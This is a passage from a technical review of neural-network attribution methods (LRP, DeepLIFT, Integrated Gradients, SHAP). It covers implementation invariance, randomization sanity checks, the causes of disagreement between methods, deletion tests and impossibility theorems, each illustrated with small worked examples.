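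*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines implementation invariance for networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. The original and reversed networks don't quite meet this condition, because at (2, −1) the original returns −1 and the reversed network returns 0. If both inputs first pass through a ReLU, the networks return equal outputs everywhere and their scores at (5, 3) don't change, so the z+ rule violates the strict definition too.

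After a network is rewired, the z+ rule can even credit an input that has no effect on the output. Suppose we add a third input, x3 = 1, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x3), with output weights of 10 and −10. Their contributions always cancel, so the output is still 3. The z+ rule ignores the −10 and divides the output in proportion to the positive contributions, which are 5 from h1 and 10 from the new neuron with weight 10. As a result, x3 scores 2 and x1 scores only 1. LRP-0 includes the negative contribution, so it gives x3 a score of 10 − 10 = 0.

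*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same technique to VGG19, an image network, in a set-up where parts of the image are disconnected from the output. Extra neurons collect signals from the disconnected parts, and their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the network computes the same function as before. However, the z+ rule now assigns nearly all of its attribution to regions that cannot affect the output.

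DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can also fail this test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* showed the problem by rearranging the ReLUs in a small network, as in this pair:

network A = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

network B = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) both return 1. In network A, the input to the last ReLU rises from −1 at the zero baseline to 1, while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of output change to input change is ½, so the scores for x1 and x2 are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. In network B, the ratio is 2/3 for ReLU(x1 − 1) and 1 for the last ReLU, so the scores are 2 and −1. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

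The chain rule guarantees that slopes don't depend on how a network divides its calculation into steps, but it doesn't guarantee this for ratios of larger changes. Whether LRP-0 passes on this pair depends on whether the software includes the biases in the denominators. If it does, LRP-0 equals gradient × input and gives 3 and −1 for both networks. If it doesn't, LRP-0 gives the same two pairs of scores as Rescale. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as implementation invariant and DeepLIFT and LRP as not. This is right for LRP as a family, though some versions pass on some networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that LRP's rules for products, which attention layers use, also violate implementation invariance.

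Failing the rewiring test is a fault in a map of the inputs, because a reader who sees (3, 0) for one network and (0, 3) for the other is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the networks use different inputs. The failure would be acceptable in a map that showed which neurons carry out the calculation, but a map of the inputs doesn't show this.

### Models that agree only on the data

Implementation invariance applies only when two predictors agree on every possible input. In practice, people compare predictors on a dataset, and agreement there is a much weaker condition.

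Suppose that x1 is at least as large as x2 in all the available data. The minimum network then returns x2 on every available input, as would a predictor that simply outputs x2. At (5, 3), both return 3. But with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.5 for the minimum network and 0 and 3 for the simpler predictor. Computing these values requires running each predictor on (0, 3), an input unlike any in the data, where the minimum network returns 0 and the simpler predictor returns 3. Gradient × input gives 0 and 3 for both because the two functions have the same slopes at (5, 3). Functions that agree on the data can differ elsewhere, and whether an attribution method's results reflect that difference depends on where the method evaluates the functions.

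*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. The study trained four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets with three random seeds, giving 360 models. It compared the models' SHAP scores only on test cases that all five put in the same class, which were 68.3% of cases on average. It used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the features identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

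Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. Pairs of tree ensembles averaged 0.676, and pairs of a tree ensemble and the logistic regression averaged 0.415. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. For defendants in the COMPAS criminal justice data whom both models classified as high-risk, the top feature was prior convictions for XGBoost (38% of the attribution) and age for the logistic regression (42%).

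These results don't contradict implementation invariance, because the models compute different functions. Two models can put a case in the same class even if one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. The logistic regression can't represent interactions the way trees can, and it was less accurate, at 0.792 on average against 0.827 for XGBoost. One should therefore expect SHAP to give different scores for the two models. An explanation of one accurate model doesn't establish what other accurate models rely on, let alone what matters in the world.

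Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement, but the main evidence is weaker than it looks. When trained on identical data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. But XGBoost with default settings makes little or no use of randomness, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap could come from the explanation software. In a test on five datasets, using LIME for all the models shrank the gap between the two kinds of pairs from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's local linear approximation, but using one method for every model may also have contributed.

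### Randomizing a trained network

Changing one weight is informative in a network with two hidden neurons, but a trained image network has millions of weights. The *randomization test* replaces whole layers of trained parameters with random ones and checks whether the map changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in two forms in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Cascading randomization randomizes layers one at a time, from the output down, until no trained parameters remain. Independent randomization randomizes a single layer and leaves the others unchanged, which helps to show which layers a map depends on. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, the cascade took 17 phases. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

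The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the code that had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation still fails for later layers, but the claim that it ignores all the parameters is too strong.

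Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird after several phases of randomization, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply by the input, so the black background of a handwritten digit scores 0 whatever the slopes are. Random slopes give the digit's pixels scores of random sign and size, but a map of the absolute scores still shows the digit's shape. A person looking at this map could easily think the network had recognised the digit.

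Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and found that the two looked very similar. In a network with one convolutional filter, they traced the similarity to the ReLUs. The slope at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and this pattern changes at an edge but stays constant across a uniform area. A map can therefore outline an object because of the architecture and the input, without reflecting anything the network learned.

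In another test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. The gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the new network had learned no real relationship between digits and labels. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, the signs of the scores changed but the shape of the digit remained.

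### Why later layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues extended the randomization test to more propagation methods, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network with 200 validation images. The z+ rule, LRP-αβ with its usual settings and several related methods produced nearly the same maps after the later layers were randomized. The maps from DeepLIFT and LRP-0 changed more.

For the z+ rule, they also proved why. The rule acts as a matrix at each layer, and each column lists the shares of relevance that one neuron passes to the neurons below it. The shares are never negative, and they add up to 1 if no relevance goes to biases. Passing relevance down through several layers multiplies their matrices.

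Suppose every layer has two neurons. The left one passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right, and the right one passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The table compares the results of starting with all the relevance on the left neuron and starting with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Start on the left: left, right | Start on the right: left, right |
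|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 4 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 56.7%, 43.3% |

After four layers, the starting point hardly matters. Each layer multiplies the difference between the columns by 70% − 40% = 30%. Two shares between 0% and 100% differ by at most 100%, so the difference between the columns cannot grow. The starting point represents the result from the layers nearer the output, including the choice of which class to explain.

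The product converges to a *rank-1 matrix*, whose columns all point in the same direction. Multiplying any relevance by such a matrix gives the same map, apart from its size and sign. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a shrinking cone. The columns of the matrix nearest the input form a cone, and each further multiplication replaces them with positive mixtures of those columns, which lie inside the cone.

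The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit with no columns that are zero or at right angles to each other. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the influence of later layers fades but may not vanish. In the minimum network, however, a single layer is enough to remove it, because the z+ rule passes all the relevance of both h1 and h2 to x1, which gives a matrix of rank 1.

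LRP-0 avoids this convergence because its shares can be negative or greater than 100%. If the left neuron passes on 150% and −50%, and the right one −100% and 200%, the difference between them grows by a factor of 2.5 at each layer. But negative shares don't always prevent convergence. LRP-αβ has them when α = 2 and β = 1, and it still converged in the experiments. It stopped converging when α and β were large enough, but its maps were then rather noisy.

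DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because a negative weight switches the sign of relevance, so positive and negative relevance can affect each other. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by altering DeepLIFT to keep the two separate, and the altered version converged.

To measure convergence directly, they left the trained network unchanged and replaced the relevance at the final layer with random numbers, five times for each image. They then compared the directions of the resulting relevance vectors as these were propagated back towards the input. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the six-layer network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

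The maps were also nearly the same for different classes. On VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable for the same photograph. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this went unnoticed because images in the standard datasets usually show one object.

The usual practice of mixing rules only partly solves the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture with LRP-0 near the output and LRP-αβ in the layers below. On VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker but couldn't change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image.

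### What a failed test can mean

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that changing the parameters should change an explanation, but argue that a map can stay similar for legitimate reasons. Binder and several co-authors helped to create LRP. They begin by noting that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly in the randomization test, yet did better than gradient-based methods at predicting which image patches would lower the output when blurred.

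One explanation lies in how the test measures similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the whole factor. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage in the test that has nothing to do with accuracy.

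The other explanation is that a partly randomized network can still behave much like the trained one. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past each block of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values, and the LRP map barely changed. If the network still computes nearly the same function, a faithful map should not change much either.

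Even without skip connections, neurons with large activations tend to remain important. In the minimum network, h1 is 5 and h2 is 2. If we draw new output weights for both from a normal distribution centred on zero, h1 still makes the larger contribution 76% of the time. If h1 were ten times as large as h2, this would rise to 94%. The layers below the randomized ones still do not respond to features that they did not respond to before, such as the smooth surface of a lake.

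Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but not which of two passing methods is better. This seems right, and it is why the reweighting test needs a step to confirm that the function has changed. But their objection doesn't explain why the z+ rule fails. Leftover similarity between two networks can't explain the result of Sixt and colleagues' experiment with random relevance, which left the trained network and all its activations intact. It also can't explain why the map stayed the same in the reweighted minimum network when the slopes changed.

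The result of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures with several objects and trained separate networks to recognise different ones. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test. When a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

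### Choosing a control and a measure

A similarity of 0.4 between the maps of a trained network and a random one is hard to interpret alone, because some of it comes from the input and the architecture. *GNN-VIEW* (October 2026), a paper on explaining Earth-system models, also compares the maps of several random networks with each other as a control. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's Integrated Gradients maps were less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to each other, which is good evidence that training changed the map.

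The result of the test can depend on how similarity between maps is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16 and tested SplitLRP, a version of LRP based on splitting the network into two parts. The rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00, and a comparison of edge directions gave about 0.99, but SSIM was 0.45 to 0.56. Judged by SSIM alone, the maps changed a lot, although the ranking of the pixels was almost the same.

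Maps from sampling methods also need to be compared with a suitable measure. In a July 2026 test on medical images, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that RISE maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, even though the ranking of the patches had changed. RISE scores are average outputs, so they are all positive and often close together. For example, the two-patch maps (10.3, 10.1) and (10.1, 10.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but opposite rankings. For maps like these, it is better to compare ranks or the overlap between the highest-scoring patches.

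Even by a good measure, a map can keep its structure when the calculation behind it has changed completely. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) compares changes in the map with changes in the calculation. It treats propagation as a set of paths from the output to the inputs, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the path probabilities of two networks. Randomizing only the layer nearest the output sharply changed the paths, and the distance soon levelled off near its value for a fully random network. The maps changed much less. After full randomization, the rank correlation with the original maps, ignoring signs, was still 0.454 for LRP-αβ on a vision transformer and 0.341 for LRP-ε on VGG-16.

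The minimum network shows how this can happen. If h2 has an output weight of 0.5, the output is 6, and the z+ rule sends 5 through h1 and 1 through h2. If the weight is 2, the output is 9, and the rule sends 5 through h1 and 4 through h2. The paths carry different shares in the two cases, but they all end at x1, so the maps are (6, 0) and (9, 0). Adding up the paths at each input discards the information about the weight, so a map doesn't necessarily reveal the weights used to calculate it.

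## Finding out why two maps disagree

Two methods can give different maps of the same prediction without either being wrong. They may measure different things, or divide the effect of an interaction among features by different conventions. A difference can also come from a bug or from too few samples, so it helps to check these causes in a fixed order.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing methods, they looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared.

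Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order.

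"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For an LSTM that classified news sentences, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Feature agreement looked better on COMPAS, but that dataset has only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three and the measure cannot fall below 0.6.

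On COMPAS, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. This is expected because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect of a small change in an input, like the investor's slopes, while the other two measure contributions.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0%. Many based the choice on a method's theory or publication date, or on which explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two used a measure of accuracy.

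### An order for the checks

Sarpong and Commey propose matching the output and the feature units first, then comparing baselines and value functions, then measuring approximation error, and only then reporting that two methods really disagree. The table extends this protocol to cover what can still differ after those steps. Each correction stays in place for the later steps, and one can stop as soon as the maps match.

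| Step | What to do | Result that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Output | Explain the same logit or probability for the same class | The maps match |
| 2. Units | Score the same pixels, patches or words, and display them in the same way | The maps match |
| 3. Baseline | Use the same replacement values | The maps match |
| 4. Value function | Use the interventional or the conditional version for both | The maps match |
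| 5. Sampling error | Repeat each method with new seeds and more samples | Repeats of one method differ as much as the two methods do |
| 6. Completeness | Compare the sum of the scores with the change in output | A method that should be complete misses the total, and fixing this makes the maps match |
| 7. Interactions | Remove features separately and together | The separate effects do not add up to the joint effect, and the methods divide the difference differently |
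| 8. Propagation rule | Change only the rule | The maps match under another rule |

Users can easily miss that two maps explain different outputs, because software sets the output by default. The data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described SHAP scores as adding up to the class probability, whereas propagation usually starts from the logit.

The choice of units matters most for images. When Krishna and colleagues scored superpixels with LIME and KernelSHAP, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.90. When they scored single pixels with gradient-based methods, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. They suggest that the level of detail may explain the contrast. But the comparisons also differ in method, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the units.

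To check whether two maps disagree about fine detail, one can add up the signed pixel scores within each superpixel and compare the maps again. Suppose that one superpixel contains two pixels with scores of 50 and −49, and another contains a single pixel with a score of 3. The first superpixel dominates the pixel map, but its total is 1, which is less than the second's 3. If the maps agree on the totals, the disagreement was about fine detail.

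When features are correlated, two maps can disagree because they use different value functions. A feature the model doesn't use can get half the credit under the conditional value function and none under the interventional one. A gradient map shows slopes, which are computed without a value function, so no setting will turn it into a map of contributions.

Sampling error is easier to rule out. In the minimum network, a Shapley estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of 0.15. The exact Shapley value of x1 is 1.5 and its Integrated Gradients score is 0, a gap of ten standard errors, which is too large for sampling error to explain. Krishna and colleagues also ruled out sampling error on COMPAS. They ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, and for the other sampled methods they added samples until the scores stopped changing much, which took 3,000 for LIME and 1,500 for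 SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

Checking completeness can expose an error in a map, but it doesn't help choose between two valid maps. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to any particular total, so a mismatch in their sum is not an error.

### How much the baseline explains

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that different baselines cause most disagreement. They illustrate this with simulated data:

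Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

X1 averages 0 and X2 averages 2. They sort the methods into four groups by what the scores measure. If a network learned this formula perfectly, the groups would score X2 = 2.5 as follows:

- *Prediction-sensitive* methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, give the slope, which is 1 for any value of X2.
- *Fixed-reference* methods, such as gradient × input and LRP-0, have a built-in reference of zero and give 2.5.
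- *Reference-based* methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, give 2.5 with a zero baseline and 0.5 with the average as the baseline.
- *Shapley-based* methods, such as DeepSHAP, compare the prediction with the average prediction and give 0.5.

The baseline can therefore reverse a ranking. If X1 is 1 in the same case, it scores 1 with either baseline, so X2 ranks above it with the zero baseline and below it with the average. But across cases, changing the baseline shifts every score for X2 by 2, so the two sets of scores for X2 have a correlation of 1. Koenen and Wright found the same pattern when they repeated the COMPAS comparison. The methods ranked features differently within each case, but for all except the plain gradient methods, each feature's scores from different methods were highly correlated across cases.

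Their main simulations used 12 features with separate effects that add up:

Y = β0 + β1·g(X1) + … + β12·g(X12) + noise

The function g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and other versions used categorical features. For each setting, they trained 200 networks and calculated the Pearson correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects on 1,000 test cases. This correlation ignores differences in average level and scale.

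The gradient and SmoothGrad did badly, sometimes with negative correlations for categorical features. LRP-αβ was also unreliable. Gradient × input came close to the true effects when these were linear but did much worse when they were nonlinear, especially if the inputs were not centred on zero. With the feature averages as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did almost as well as the Shapley-based methods. In a second experiment with weak, medium and strong effects (β of 0.1, 0.4 and 1), the Shapley-based methods did somewhat better on the weak and medium ones.

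A further simulation tested whether each method could rank the ten features that affected the outcome above the ten that did not. The gradient methods did very well this time, nearly perfectly for linear effects, whereas Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single baseline had clear weaknesses. A feature's slope often indicates whether the feature matters at all, even though it is a poor measure of the feature's contribution.

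Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement "is mainly caused by different baselines". This is convincing for their simulations, but the design rules out most other causes. As they acknowledge, they used no interactions or correlated features. Without interactions, changing a feature from its baseline value has the same effect whatever the other features are, so leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same score at a shared baseline. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) state this result for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. Without correlations, the interventional and conditional value functions also agree. Baselines could still be the main cause of disagreement in real networks, but these simulations can't establish that.

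### Interactions at a shared baseline

The minimum network shows the effect of interactions between features, which Koenen and Wright left out. With the same zero baseline, the two features get 3 and 3 from leave-one-out, 1.5 and 1.5 from Shapley values, and 0 and 3 from Integrated Gradients. Removing the features separately and then together tests for an interaction. Here the separate drops in output add up to 6 but the joint drop is only 3, so the features interact.

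An interaction between features makes disagreement possible but not certain. Feng and colleagues prove that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on plain products such as x1·x2. At (5, 3) with a zero baseline, both methods give each feature 7.5 of the output of 15. They disagree on x1·x2². At (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 because neither feature has any effect alone. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2 because x2 is two of the three factors in x1·x2·x2.

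Testing pairs of features can miss an interaction. If any one of three features can keep the output at 1, removing one or two of them has no effect, and only removing all three lowers it to 0. In an image, removing whole regions as well as pairs of patches can reveal such interactions. Integrated Gradients also uses points partway between the baseline and the input, so one should repeat the test with partial replacements before ruling out an interaction.

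A trained network can also contain small interactions that are absent from the data. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated cases from an additive formula, for which the two methods should agree exactly. The methods gave slightly different scores for the fitted networks, though Feng and colleagues did not consider the differences substantial.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues define a property that shows how well a map accounts for groups of features. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group of n features, the scores of the group add up to the drop in output when all n are removed:

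sum of the scores in the group = f(x) − f(x with the group set to zero)

Leave-one-out satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When n is the total number of features, the property is the same as completeness.

This property underlies their proof that the scores match the effect of removing every group of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. The proof covers gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and leave-one-out. In a linear model, each method scores a feature as its weight times its value, and the scores for any group add up to the effect of removing that group. Conversely, suppose removing two features together has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. If their scores match the separate effects, they cannot add up to the joint effect, so either Sensitivity-1 or Sensitivity-2 fails.

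The condition is so strict partly because the comparison includes gradient × input. In x1² + x2, the features do not interact, and leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both attribute x1² to x1 and x2 to x2. Gradient × input attributes 2·x1² to x1, and this disagreement comes from the function's curvature.

Real networks are rarely linear, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to satisfying the property. For each group size, they drew 100 random groups of features and correlated the summed scores with the actual drops in output, averaging over about a thousand inputs. Leave-one-out was best for very small groups, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For larger groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods were equivalent and the correlation was close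 to its maximum for almost every group size, which suggests that the network treated each word almost independently.

Ancona and colleagues also compared two maps of a handwritten zero from the MNIST digits. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but leave-one-out did not. Someone might prefer the Integrated Gradients map because the empty centre makes the digit look like a zero. Instead of judging the maps by appearance, the researchers tested them by setting pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest scores. The output changed faster at first with the leave-one-out ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with the Integrated Gradients ranking.

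Both maps are useful, since leave-one-out found the pixels with the strongest individual effects, while Integrated Gradients found pixels that mattered more as a group. If several pixels in the centre all show that it is empty, changing just one may make little difference. The result also depends on the replacement value. Pixel values ran from −1 for background to 1 for ink, so setting a background pixel to zero made it grey, halfway to ink. The test therefore measured the effect of filling in the centre, not of making it blank.

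### Isolating the propagation rule

A propagation map can differ from the others even when the features do not interact. Take the network

output = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)

At (5, 3) the output is 2. With a zero baseline, leave-one-out, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 all give 5 to x1 and −3 to x2. The z+ rule gives 2 to x1 and 0 to x2 because it ignores the negative contribution. If switching from z+ to LRP-0 makes the maps match, the choice of rule caused the disagreement.

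Integrated Gradients is a useful control in a network with interactions, because its exact scores depend only on the function the network computes. If DeepLIFT's Rescale scores differ from them at the same baseline, the difference comes from how the Rescale rule handles the network's internal steps. One can then change the rule one layer at a time to find where the maps diverge. Comparing Integrated Gradients with Shapley values does not test the rule, because Shapley values also depend only on the function.

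### Scoring maps by deletion and insertion

When two maps still disagree, people often run a test to decide between them. One such test, the *deletion test*, removes the highest-scoring features first. Petsiuk and colleagues used it on RISE. An *insertion test* starts from the baseline and adds those features first. A good ranking should change the output quickly in both tests.

These tests also remove features, so their results depend on replacement values and unrealistic inputs, as subset sampling's do. When a test uses the same units and replacement as leave-one-out, no other map can do better than leave-one-out on the first removal, because the feature leave-one-out ranks first is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most.

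The tests can also fail to distinguish maps that disagree completely. In the minimum network, deleting either feature first takes the output from 3 to 0, and it stays at 0 when the other is deleted. Inserting either feature first leaves the output at 0, and inserting the other raises it to 3. The maps (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) therefore all get the same result.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (October 2026) has a similar tie. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues trained LSTMs on NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark to predict how many cycles an aircraft engine has left. To compare Integrated Gradients with occlusion of small patches of sensor readings, they set the 20% of readings with the largest scores to zero.

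| Data | Change in prediction, Integrated Gradients | Change in prediction, occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| FD001, one operating condition | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles |
| FD002, six operating conditions | 41.5 cycles | 60.8 cycles |
| FD004, six operating conditions | 35.1 cycles | 51.6 cycles |

Occlusion did much better on the two harder datasets, FD002 and FD004, but the comparison favours it. Both methods and the test used zero as the baseline, but only occlusion directly measures the effect of setting readings to zero. These results also come from one trained network per dataset and 20 engines. The near tie on FD001 does not show that the two maps agreed, because different readings can produce the same total change.

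Nguyen and colleagues also trained a second network on FD001 with a different random seed. The rank correlation between the two networks' maps was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Adding a little noise to the inputs changed the maps much less, with correlations of about 0.98. Maps from two training runs can therefore disagree even when the method and settings are the same, so a fair comparison of methods has to use the same trained network.

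Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) note in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that when two features carry the same information, removing one has little effect while the other remains, even if a map correctly ranks the removed feature first. They prefer to remove the lowest-scoring features first and check how long the predictor stays accurate. A map that captures all the relevant information should do well on this test.

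Another option is to retrain the predictor after each round of removals, so that altered inputs are part of its training data and it can learn to handle the replacement values. But the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map always highlights the outline of a cat, blanking those pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole that the new predictor can learn to recognise. The test also measures what a new predictor can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original one used.

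Deletion tests are defensible because they need no correct map to compare against and they measure how the prediction changes when inputs are removed. If an engineer wants to know what the network would predict without certain sensor readings, replacing those readings with realistic values is the right experiment. The results are more convincing if they hold for several replacements, including at least one that neither method used to compute its scores.

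Researchers who turn to other metrics still have to choose among them. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods on 20 metrics in which conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. They also measured how much the maps of chest X-ray classifiers overlapped before and after further training. InceptionV3's maps were more stable than DenseNet201's with LayerCAM (an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699) but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690). The choice of attribution method can change which network looks more reliable.

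### Tests with a known answer

Simulated data come from a known formula, such as Koenen and Wright's additive formulas, so researchers can check maps against it. But the formula describes the data, and what the network has learned may differ from it. If the network has learned a weak effect badly, an accurate map of the network will match the formula poorly.

Schwenke and Atzmueller reduce this problem by using small datasets built from logical rules such as AND and OR. The datasets contain every possible combination of input values, so if a network classifies them all correctly, we know its decision in every case. Some inputs have no effect on the answer, and a useful map should not score these above inputs that matter. In their experiments, every method they analysed missed necessary information in some situations, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

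Even when the rule is known, there may be more than one correct map. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, a map can highlight just one of them, which is enough to explain the answer, or both, to include all the relevant information.

Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore also test second-order scores, which are scores for pairs of features. In the minimum network with a zero baseline, x1 and x2 each contribute 0 alone, and the pair contributes 3. Scoring the pair separately removes the disagreement, which came from how the two methods divide the 3 between the features. Shapley values split it equally, and Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x2. The drawback is the number of scores, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs.

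### What scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

People often use a map to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant might see a positive score for income and conclude that earning more would raise the chance of approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from SHAP or Integrated Gradients cannot generally support such conclusions.

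Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as rising or falling as a feature increases, and sees only the scores. The theorem has two main assumptions:

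- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If "rising" is the default answer, specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering "rising" when the model's output rises, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering "falling" when it falls. Their sum is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

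To see why, suppose that a model has one feature, the input is 10, the baseline is 0, and the model outputs 5 at both points. Completeness then requires a score of 5 − 5 = 0. The output of one such model could rise between 9 and 11 while the output of another falls, so a score of 0 doesn't show how the model behaves near the input. Changing either model's output at 0 can produce any other score without changing its behaviour near 10. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof extends this construction to models with many features.

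Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that disagreement is unavoidable because no method can satisfy a short list of properties at once. The original theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties it assumes.

The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't by itself show that the scores mislead people about typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every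 method was close to guessing.

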